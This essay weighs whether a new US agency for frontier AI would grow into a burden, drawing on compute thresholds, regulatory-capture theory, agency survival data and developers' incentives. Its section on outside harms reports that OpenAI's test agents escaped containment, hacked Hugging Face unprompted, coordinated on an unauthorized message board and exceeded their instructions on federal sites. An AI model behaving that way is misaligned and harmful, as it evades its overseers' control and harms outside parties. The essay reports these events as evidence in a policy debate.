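# Would a New Government Agency for Frontier AI Become a Bureaucratic Burden?

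## What light-touch and heavy-handed oversight mean

Governments oversee the most capable AI models through laws, public bodies and voluntary agreements. The European Union, California and New York have statutes on the development of these models. The United States has no such federal statute, and members of Congress have proposed new agencies to fill the gap. Critics argue that such an agency, even if modest at first, will grow, slow useful products and come to serve established interests. Supporters argue that a narrow agency is prudent because the possible harms are so large and developers are under such strong competitive pressure to cut corners.

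### Which models and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven such models in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimated that only five to ten companies in the United States can afford to compete at this level, which costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

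"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether the rules apply to it. Lawmakers have mostly based the threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the EU's AI Act and ten times higher, 10^26, in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Compute is a rough measure of capability, so a threshold of 10^26 training operations can miss capable models and include weaker ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that set performance records. Its source is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. As computing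 gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier also exceed the threshold. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 by 2030.

There are other ways to define what the rules cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes by performance, and counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of tests trail the best systems by a year at most. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models, such as any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another option, in which Congress could write a basic definition and let an agency fill in and update the details. That keeps the definition current, but it also gives the agency a say in how far its own authority reaches. California chose a compromise in which a state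 department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### What an agency can do

An agency has only the powers that a statute grants it. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants Congress to create such a commission and says it could be "relatively weak" or "extraordinarily powerful". Its strength would depend largely on how many of six powers Congress gave it.

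The mildest power is collecting reports. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovery, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Rulemaking goes further by letting an agency write its own binding rules. Sunstein would have courts review those rules and perhaps require the agency to weigh costs against benefits. Inspection lets officials check a company's reports against what it does. Inspection is continuous in nuclear power, the most intensive model that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention.

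The burden of a fine varies widely. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the state's Attorney General must sue to collect them. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Licensing requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model, which it could otherwise release unless somebody had grounds to stop it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers licences for training a model, publishing its weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), and giving customers access to it over the internet. Officials who must decide before training have the least evidence, since there is no finished model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route to licensing,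 in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and in time perhaps need approval. A supporter would see this as caution in proportion to the risk, while a critic would see a reporting duty turning into a licence.

The last power, halting, means ordering a company to stop training a model or to withdraw one from use. The US government already has some version of this power. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The government can therefore intervene heavily even if Congress passes none of its proposals.

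### Four questions inside "light" and "heavy"

People in this debate rarely define "light-touch" and "heavy-handed", and when they do, their definitions differ. Adam Thierer's testimony at the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* describes European technology regulation as heavy-handed because its rules are very detailed and apply before any harm has occurred. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) uses "light touch" to mean relying on existing legal doctrines and dealing with harms instead of speculative risks. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, contrasts a Congress keen on heavy-handed rules with a White House that prefers a light touch. The two terms cover at least four separate questions.

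How heavy oversight is depends partly on whether a law applies to models, to companies or to particular uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can be more onerous than rules on models, even though they may sound the mildest because they leave developers alone. In their view, every business that wants to use the technology has to do the paperwork, and some will decide not to use it.

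Forms of oversight also differ in timing. Licensing applies before any harm occurs, while lawsuits come afterward. Disclosure falls in between. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model, but nobody has to approve the report.

Oversight also varies in discretion, meaning how much officials decide case by case. A threshold such as "more than 10^26 operations" leaves them little to decide, while a standard such as "unacceptable risk" leaves them a great deal. Two common complaints conflict here. Thierer objects to detailed rules, but detail is one of the main ways to limit officials' discretion. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. A statute can satisfy both only if it imposes few duties and states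 them exactly.

The remaining question is how severe the sanctions are, from a small fine to the loss of the right to operate.

Two hypothetical regimes show that a rule covering few companies can restrict each of them far more than a rule covering many. The first, the Hold Rule, covers only the six companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI development. An administrator may hold back any new model whose risks seem "unacceptable", which the statute doesn't define, and has no deadline for deciding. The second, the Filing Rule, covers all 50,000 businesses that sell a product containing an AI model. Each must submit a two-page form within 30 days after launch. A clerk checks that the form is complete, and the penalty for filing late is $500.

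The Hold Rule is thousands of times lighter than the other rule when measured by the number of companies it covers, but much heavier for each of those companies. When a bill's sponsor promises that it will affect "only a handful of companies", the sponsor has answered the question about coverage but not the other three.

### Four kinds of burden

The most familiar kind of burden is compliance cost, the money and staff time a company spends on meeting a rule. Researchers can measure it with timesheets, invoices and surveys. If the form in the Filing Rule takes four hours at $75 an hour, it costs each business $300, or $15 million across all of them.

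The burden of oversight should include only the extra spending it causes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies already produce much of the information a disclosure law would ask for, and SB 53 lets a developer meet its reporting duty in the technical document it already publishes with a model. Truth on the Market raises the concern that a company answering to many states may have to repeat similar work for each. Oversight also costs the government money. The California report cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to run its mandatory incident reporting, though that scheme covers far more companies than a frontier AI law would.

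Cost of delay is the benefit that people lose while a useful product waits for permission. The waiting time is easy to find because agencies record when an application arrives and when they decide, but the product's value is harder to estimate. If the Hold Rule delays a model by 60 days, and the model would have been worth $5 million a day to its users, the gross loss is $300 million. An analyst should then subtract the loss for any of those days the company would have spent on its own testing, and credit the agency for any serious fault found because of the hold.

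Uncertainty is a burden even when the average wait is short. A company can plan around a fixed wait of 60 days, but not around one that averages 60 days and may last five or 300. Measures of this uncertainty include the spread of decision times, how often an agency changes its rules, and how much more investors charge to fund a project that needs approval. An agency can also reduce uncertainty by setting a clear standard. Where the only rule is a general duty to take reasonable care, a company may not learn what the duty required until a court rules against it.

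The products that nobody attempts are the hardest losses to see, because an idea that an engineer drops when approval looks too slow or expensive leaves no record, as a rejected application would. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about this most with rules on how AI is used, because lawmakers base them on today's assumptions about how business works and may outlaw a better way before anyone has tried it. Small companies are probably the most likely to give up. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could disproportionately burden developers with fewer resources and concentrate the market in a few large ones.

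Researchers can't observe the missing products directly, just as they can't observe the accidents that an agency prevents. They can compare how many companies enter a field before and after a rule, or in countries with and without it. They can also look for models clustered just below a threshold. For example, a cluster at 9 × 10^25 operations would suggest that developers were holding back to stay under a 10^26 threshold. These methods all depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, so critics can easily exaggerate this burden and supporters can easily ignore it.

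### Types of oversight body

A new agency has its own head, staff and budget, and works only on AI. That should build expertise, but it may also give the agency reasons to expand. Sunstein prefers a five-member commission independent of the President, but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make that independence unlikely to last. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a broad agency that would handle safety testing, competition and data protection together, because they think Washington has spent decades stretching old laws to cover new technologies, with poor results.

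The main alternative is to give new duties to a body that already exists. California did this in SB 53, under which incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General enforces the law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours the same approach at federal level, with each existing regulator handling AI in its own field. It argues that a model that helps radiologists read scans raises different questions from one that writes social media posts. This approach suits particular uses better than general-purpose models, whose risks may not fall within a single field.

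A testing institute can examine models without the power to give orders. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models and does its deeper safety checks with developers who volunteer. An executive order of June 2026 kept model-sharing with federal evaluators voluntary and, according to the Hoover Institution, ruled out interpreting the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. This approach imposes little burden but provides little protection against a developer that declines to take part.

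Liability works through the courts and needs no standing regulator. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the Attorney General sue those who failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, but the judgment comes after the harm, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what any company can pay.

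Private bodies can also do part of the work under public supervision. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private assessor, licensed by government, that checks a developer's safety measures. In 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a larger version modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. If they are right, Congress would still have to decide who supervises a FINRA for AI.

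### Why older regulators count as evidence

The United States has never had an agency with binding powers over frontier AI, but it has given other bodies the power to license, inspect and halt risky technologies. Those bodies faced some of the same pressures from legislators, industry and the public, and their history shows whether a modest mandate stayed modest. Bommasani and colleagues likewise treat historical cases as legitimate evidence where a technology is too new to have much of a record. The comparison is loose, since AI changes much faster than reactors or medicines do. The choice of cases matters even more. Regulators become notorious because they were slow, or grew, or failed, so a sample of notorious regulators is biased toward the critics' conclusion. A fair selection has to include agencies that stayed small, laws that created no new office and institutes that never had binding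 powers. Even then, a handful of cases can show what made an agency heavier or kept it light, but not how often agencies in general go wrong.

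## Why a small agency might grow into a burden

The libertarian case against a small AI agency is mainly a prediction that its narrow remit will expand. The prediction rests on four premises, about officials' incentives, blame, lobbying and how long agencies last. Economists and political scientists have tested several of these premises on other agencies.

### 1. Officials gain from a larger remit

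In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to maximize its total budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget, and that even a public-spirited official needs money to change things. He also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature its whole output for one lump sum, as a take-it-or-leave-it deal.

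His worked example shows why such a bureau becomes too large. The first unit of its service is worth 200 to the public, and each further unit is worth 1 less. A competitive industry with the same costs would produce 100 units for 10,000, and customers would get 5,000 more in value than they paid. The bureau keeps growing until the total value of its output equals the total cost, at about 167 units and a budget of 19,444. At that size, one more unit is worth about 33 and costs about 158. The bureau may do each task without waste, but the loss on its excess work cancels everything the public gained from the useful part.

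The evidence for this model is weak. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, reported the first direct tests and found that research on government spending and employment supported neither of the two sets of predictions he examined. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (2006) concludes that most later tests also found that the model had limited validity. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) instead calls the record mixed, partly because any test must make an assumption about how closely the legislature watches the bureau. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) found that senior federal executives wanted less spending than the general public, including on issues their own departments handled.

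These tests are about budgets, however, and a regulator with a small budget can still impose a heavy burden because the companies pay most of the cost of its rules. Twenty officials with the power to hold back a model could cost the public far more than their salaries. The critics' argument therefore requires only that some officials want more authority, whether or not Niskanen's model is right in general. That is much easier to believe, but it is also much less of a general rule about how agencies behave.

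### 2. Officials are blamed for visible harms but not for lost benefits

An official who decides whether to approve AI models has a career reason to delay approving them. If the official approves a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a water system, reporters can find out who approved it. If the official instead holds the model back for six months, most of the people it would have helped never learn what they missed.

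Regulators do get blamed for visible harm. *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, notes that critics held regulators largely responsible for the mortgage crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, saying they had been too close to the industries they oversaw. Researchers have sometimes measured the cost of caution as well. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler blamed delay on legal procedure and on officials' concern for their own survival. He cited a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay.

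This premise is weaker for frontier AI because a large developer knows what each week of delay costs and can tell Congress, the press and its customers. Nobody can do the same for the products that small companies never attempt. The premise also matters much more for an agency that approves models than for one that only collects reports, because the latter can't make developers wait.

### 3. Organized groups will lobby the agency

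Stigler's article is the usual source for the idea of regulatory capture, although he didn't use the phrase in it. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and officials run it mainly for that industry's benefit. Government can compel people, and industries want to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, suppress substitutes and fix prices. Keeping out rivals is often worth more than a subsidy, because new rivals would take a share of the subsidy. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Voters rarely stop such arrangements because each loses too little to have much reason to study the matter, while a few companies gain a lot.

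Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where trucks threatened the railroads less because the average rail journey was long. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half the variation among the 48 states. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. These limits are the closest precedent for the libertarian worry about AI, because an established industry was using regulation to hold back a new technology.

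Carrigan and Coglianese describe another explanation for the truck limits. Thinly populated states have long rail journeys, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so officials who cared only about public safety might have set similar limits. Events also went against the theory within a few years. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing barriers that Stigler expected industries to keep. Companies also failed to stop a wave of costly environmental rules. A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

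The economist Sam Peltzman later proposed a more moderate version, in which a regulator seeks support from every interested group and gives none of them everything it wants. He also warned that useful rules can favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples: large drug companies can more easily afford than small ones to prove that a medicine works, and many smaller banks left the market after the 2010 financial reforms.

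Organized groups will lobby an AI agency, but they won't all want it to grow. A leading developer might welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. A profession that fears losing work to AI might want rules that hold back every developer. Developers might also spend heavily to keep the agency weak. Lobbying could therefore produce a regulator that does too little as easily as one that does too much.

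### 4. Agencies rarely shrink

Political scientists long regarded government agencies as close to immortal. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman studied 421 US agencies and found that only 27, about 6%, had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, showed that this sample favored survivors. Kaufman had looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that were created and abolished between those years. He had also covered only the executive departments, which left out the independent regulatory commissions.

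Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure, 59%.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and function together, even when its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but created a Surface Transportation Board to do what remained of its job. Lewis's figures may therefore overstate how much relief a regulated company gets when an agency ends.

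An AI agency created by Congress would also be relatively durable. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. He also found that the risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk is highest about five years after an agency starts work. They argue that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs. Critics who failed to close a new AI agency around that time would therefore find it harder later.

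Federal agencies have also become larger on average. ProMarket (2022) counts 10 agencies with a total of 15,000 workers in the 1900s and 117 with a total of 1.4 million in 2019. The average therefore rose from 1,500 workers to about 12,000, although some later agencies may have started out larger. The number of new rules issued each year is easier to reduce. According to The Washington Times (2026), federal agencies issued 2,441 final rules in 2025, the lowest number on record. But fewer new rules still add to the total unless they repeal old ones.

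### What accumulated rules cost

Critics care about this stock because rules that look harmless one at a time may do damage together. *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2016), a paper by Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto for the free-market Mercatus Center, gives the best-known estimate of the damage. It estimates that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 slowed US economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. By that estimate, if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, the economy would have been about $4 trillion, or roughly a quarter, larger in 2012.

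The economists measured regulation with a database called RegData, which uses software to count words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rulebook and to estimate which industries each passage affects. They then fitted a model of business investment to these counts. In the model, money and effort that a company spends on compliance cannot go toward improving its products, and the lost improvements compound from year to year.

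The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings ‘Trickle Down’ Illogic to Regulatory ‘Costs’ Estimates* objects that the calculation leaves out the benefits of rules and assumes that companies would have invested the money well. Its counterexample is a 1978 rule on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. Cases among American textile workers fell from about 50,000 in the early 1970s to around 700 in the mid-1980s. After companies bought new equipment to comply, the industry's annual productivity growth rose from about 2.5% to 3.5%. The rule may not account for all of that increase, but the case shows that compliance spending can also be productive investment.

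Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) also used RegData, in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, to test whether federal rules explained why Americans were starting fewer businesses and changing jobs less. They found no significant link. New establishments fell from 13.7% of the total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, but the decline was similar in heavily and lightly regulated industries. This doesn't refute the $4 trillion estimate, since rules could reduce total output without changing how often companies open and close. It does make that estimate harder to accept when it comes from only one model.

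Even free-market writers disagree about the total cost of regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why we need a regulatory budget* uses a figure of roughly $2 trillion a year but concedes that people will never agree on the costs and benefits. McLaughlin (2026) favors limits such as a regulatory budget, or a requirement to remove an old rule for each new one, but warns that these are easy to game when nobody agrees on what to count.

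Counting restrictive words is a particularly poor way to measure the burden of AI oversight. The Hold Rule, which lets an administrator block a model indefinitely, might need only one or two such words, while the instructions for the Filing Rule's two-page form might contain fifty. Even a perfect estimate for the whole federal rulebook would be of little use in judging an agency that covers five or ten companies.

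### 5. So a narrow AI regulator will not stay narrow

The policy writer Dean Ball described how a small agency might grow into a burden in a 2024 essay, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, on his site Hyperdimensional. He based his argument on California's SB 1047, a bill then before the legislature, but meant it to apply to any regulator of AI models.

Ball starts with the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created. As he describes it, the office would receive and file developers' safety certifications. It couldn't approve or reject a model. He then supposes that the feared catastrophes don't happen, which would leave the staff with little to do and a wish to prove their value. If catastrophes did happen, he thinks the FBI and other agencies would step in anyway.

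Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' union asks its allies in the legislature for help. Ball expects large general-purpose models to beat specialized ones, so the division probably already oversees the models that teach these children. Legislators and the union want to know whether the models are biased, follow the state curriculum or show children adult material. The division has no legal authority to investigate any of this, but as the state's expert on frontier models it can join the discussion without a new law. It also knows the legislature controls its budget.

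The staff now re-examine the certifications on file. Developers have had to give reasonable assurance that their models are safe, and experts disagree about what that requires. An official who wants to find a certification inadequate can probably use their discretion to do so. The next steps are a stern letter, a subpoena for the company's internal records and perhaps a civil suit by the division or the state's Attorney General. Unlike the letter, the subpoena and the suit require enforcement powers, which the original law has already granted in Ball's scenario. A judge could still reject the case, but the company would already have incurred legal fees.

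The legislature has to act only at the end, when it rewards the division with wider authority and more staff. Ball also found that the division could have widened its authority without another vote. The bill covered an original model only if it cost at least $100 million to train, but it let the division set the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The division could have lowered that threshold to cover many AI products for schools or law firms.

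Ball argues from incentives and doesn't estimate how likely his scenario is. Any single version of it is improbable because it requires many steps, but AI could threaten many professions, and Ball is considering a period of 10 to 20 years. Even a 5% chance of serious expansion each year would mean a 54% chance over 15 years, though nobody knows whether 5% is close to the true figure.

The bill's vague safety standard lets staff reopen a certification, and its movable threshold lets them extend regulation to new products. A law with a fixed threshold and a plain checklist would prevent both, and anyone who wanted a wider remit would have to win a public vote. One reader similarly asked whether a law could list the exact situations in which the regulator may intervene. Ball partly agreed, but preferred to leave narrow interventions to the Attorney General or other law enforcement. He objected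 to "creating people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models".

That would remove the idle specialists but not the political pressure. A teachers' union can also lobby California's Attorney General, who is an elected politician. Another reader asked why it would be wrong for officials to check whether AI teaching is biased or unsafe for children. If voters want an answer and the legislature openly gives an agency the job, the agency has grown, but through the ordinary democratic process. Ball's case is much stronger against an agency that uses a safety law to intervene in a dispute about schools.

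Other libertarians object to more than the agency. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a commentary on SB 53 and other new state laws, argues that government should regulate AI "as little as possible". It describes officials as a B-team that can't keep up with the engineers, and warns that states will create a patchwork of rules. SB 53 gave its duties to existing state offices, so R Street objects to the rules themselves, whoever enforces them. The trouble in Ball's scenario comes from officials' incentives, so it would arise even if the officials were brilliant. He and R Street both preferred federal action to separate state laws, but a single national agency would answer R Street's complaint about the patchwork and not Ball's main objection. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, complains that the government's power to punish AI companies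 is only loosely limited, which applies with or without a new agency.

### Would having no agency lead to a worse law?

Some people who share Ball's fears still want a modest regulator. One of his readers imagined a scandal, such as a teacher using AI to conceal crimes against pupils. In this reader's view, an existing agency would give in to the pressure and do something to look useful. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law during the panic, and that law would probably be broader, with all the same bad incentives.

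Ball called this a reasonable concern. He said companies and policy analysts should prepare for such risks in advance, and that they had much cheaper ways to do so than a permanent agency. If catastrophic risks became obvious, he expected governments to give new powers to a new or existing body. If the risks didn't become obvious, the state would be paying for two dozen "LLM police" with nothing to do. The reader wasn't reassured, and pointed out that new media have repeatedly caused moral panics in which calls for calm had little political success.

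Both expect a scare to produce more regulation. They disagree about whether an existing agency would absorb the pressure or give politicians a convenient place to put new powers, and neither offered a case that settles it. Ball's plan to wait also depends on the first serious incident being small enough to learn from. A supporter who fears a sudden disaster would consider the salaries of two dozen underemployed officials a small price for being prepared.

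Congress could reduce the harm from a wrong guess by creating the agency for a limited time. Lewis's model implies that agencies designed to be temporary ended at more than three times the rate of otherwise similar ones. Many of these temporary agencies had a job with a natural end, such as cleaning up after a banking crisis, but AI oversight has no obvious end. Even so, a sunset clause would close the agency unless its supporters won a vote to keep it, while a permanent agency would stay open until its opponents had the votes to close it.

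## Why high stakes and competition might justify a narrow agency

Supporters of an AI agency can accept most of what Ball says about officials, because their argument starts with developers' incentives. An AI disaster could do enormous damage to people who didn't build or use the model. Courts and insurers can't make a company pay for a loss far larger than its assets. A developer that slows down alone to avoid such a loss may lose customers to its rivals, and outsiders can't judge how much risk it is taking unless they can inspect its work. Supporters conclude that, if these premises are true, a public body with a narrow job is worth the burden it creates.

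### Some harms would be very large and fall on outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped from the isolated system meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and involved about 700 agents, which coordinated it on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized.

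Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That jump from minimal damage to hundreds of billions is one executive's forecast. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. Delay could also be catastrophic. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The July break-in is good evidence that a developer can expose strangers to risks they never accepted, but much weaker evidence of how large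 the harm could become.

Government control doesn't remove the hazard either. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, also announced serious failures to contain agents that summer.

### Courts and insurance may not cover the largest losses

A court can't take more from a company than the company has. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. All of that money would cover about 8% of a $1 trillion loss. The company's business is also worth something, but probably much less after it has caused a disaster.

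This limit on losses weakens a company's reasons to be careful before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in total and runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage to the public is $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million, because they can't lose more than $100 billion. A safety measure that removed the whole risk for $500 million would bring society benefits worth twice its cost, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

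A law could require developers to buy insurance. Insurers would then charge careless developers more, and might inspect them before selling a policy. This could work well for ordinary accidents. But insurers would have no past cases to help them price a trillion-dollar loss, and one faulty model might lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day. Insurers would probably cap payouts, leaving the largest losses uncovered.

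Defenders of liability can answer that leading AI developers are far richer than most companies that cause accidents, so the threat of a lawsuit should deter a wide range of harms. Courts could also punish near misses heavily, which would make companies more careful before a disaster. California has already sued OpenAI over the July break-in. These are good reasons to leave smaller harms to the courts. But liability doesn't help with a loss too large for any company to pay, and a court can punish a near miss only if somebody outside the company learns of it.

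### A developer that slows down alone can lose

Competition between developers can make safety work expensive even when they would all like more of it. Suppose two equal companies are each considering a month of extra testing that would save them $2 billion apiece in lawsuits and embarrassing failures. If only one tests, it loses $5 billion in sales to its rival and ends up $3 billion worse off. If both test, each loses only $1 billion from selling later and ends up $1 billion better off. But each could gain even more by promising to wait and then breaking the promise, so both need a way to check that the other complies.

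Real developers describe their position in similar terms. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and it describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. A Lawfare essay quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

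Companies have trouble making that deal themselves. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed a joint pause at a staff meeting but might find it hard to get rivals to agree. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that this legal risk may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

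Congress could remove the legal risk with an antitrust exemption, without creating a new agency. An exemption would cost less and give officials few powers that they could expand. But it would only let developers make an agreement, and a developer that preferred to race could still refuse to join. A statute would bind every developer it covers, though somebody would still have to check compliance.

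Amodei (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which safer companies win staff and customers, and rivals copy them. Amodei asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He still considers the race to the bottom "very real" and wants legislation.

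Developers' calls for regulation are also suspect, because the leader may benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's proposals would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also notes that Anthropic is winning the race, but agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. He objects to letting executives set the pace, which is a reason for public control rather than for leaving them alone. Both pieces give Congress reason not to copy a developer's draft.

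### Do the voluntary pauses weaken the case?

Developers slowed down several times in 2026 without any law requiring it. OpenAI halted some of its training during the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, until October 1, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

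Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give the company time to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement.

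This shows that competition has not made caution impossible. Critics can fairly say that some of what an agency would require is already happening, and that supporters should credit the agency only with the extra safety it would add.

But the pauses may not have set the companies back much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's model implies that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this slightly understates the effect. The delay applies to one large training run while the company's other research continues. Six weeks of extra security work may still be valuable, but the delay gives the rest of society little extra time.

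The evidence fits a moderate version of the supporters' premise. Companies will make some sacrifices for safety, especially after an embarrassing incident, but nobody has yet seen one give up a large lead. Altman and Amodei have both asked for collective limits as well as pausing on their own, which suggests they don't expect voluntary action to be enough.

If the estimate is right, a law that made every developer wait six weeks before a big training run could be expensive and gain only a few days. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Lifland predicts that if a company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The shorter wait has more effect because it interrupts the process by which AI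 speeds up its own development.

### Rivalry with China is a different argument

Competition with China counts against an agency. A US statute can bind OpenAI and Anthropic equally, so neither loses customers to the other by obeying it, but it can't bind a developer in China. In the two-company example, a third company that the law didn't cover could take the sales the other two gave up.

Trump made this argument in September 2026 when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon reports that he said critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Amodei also opposes stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow it. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, the most important input for frontier models.

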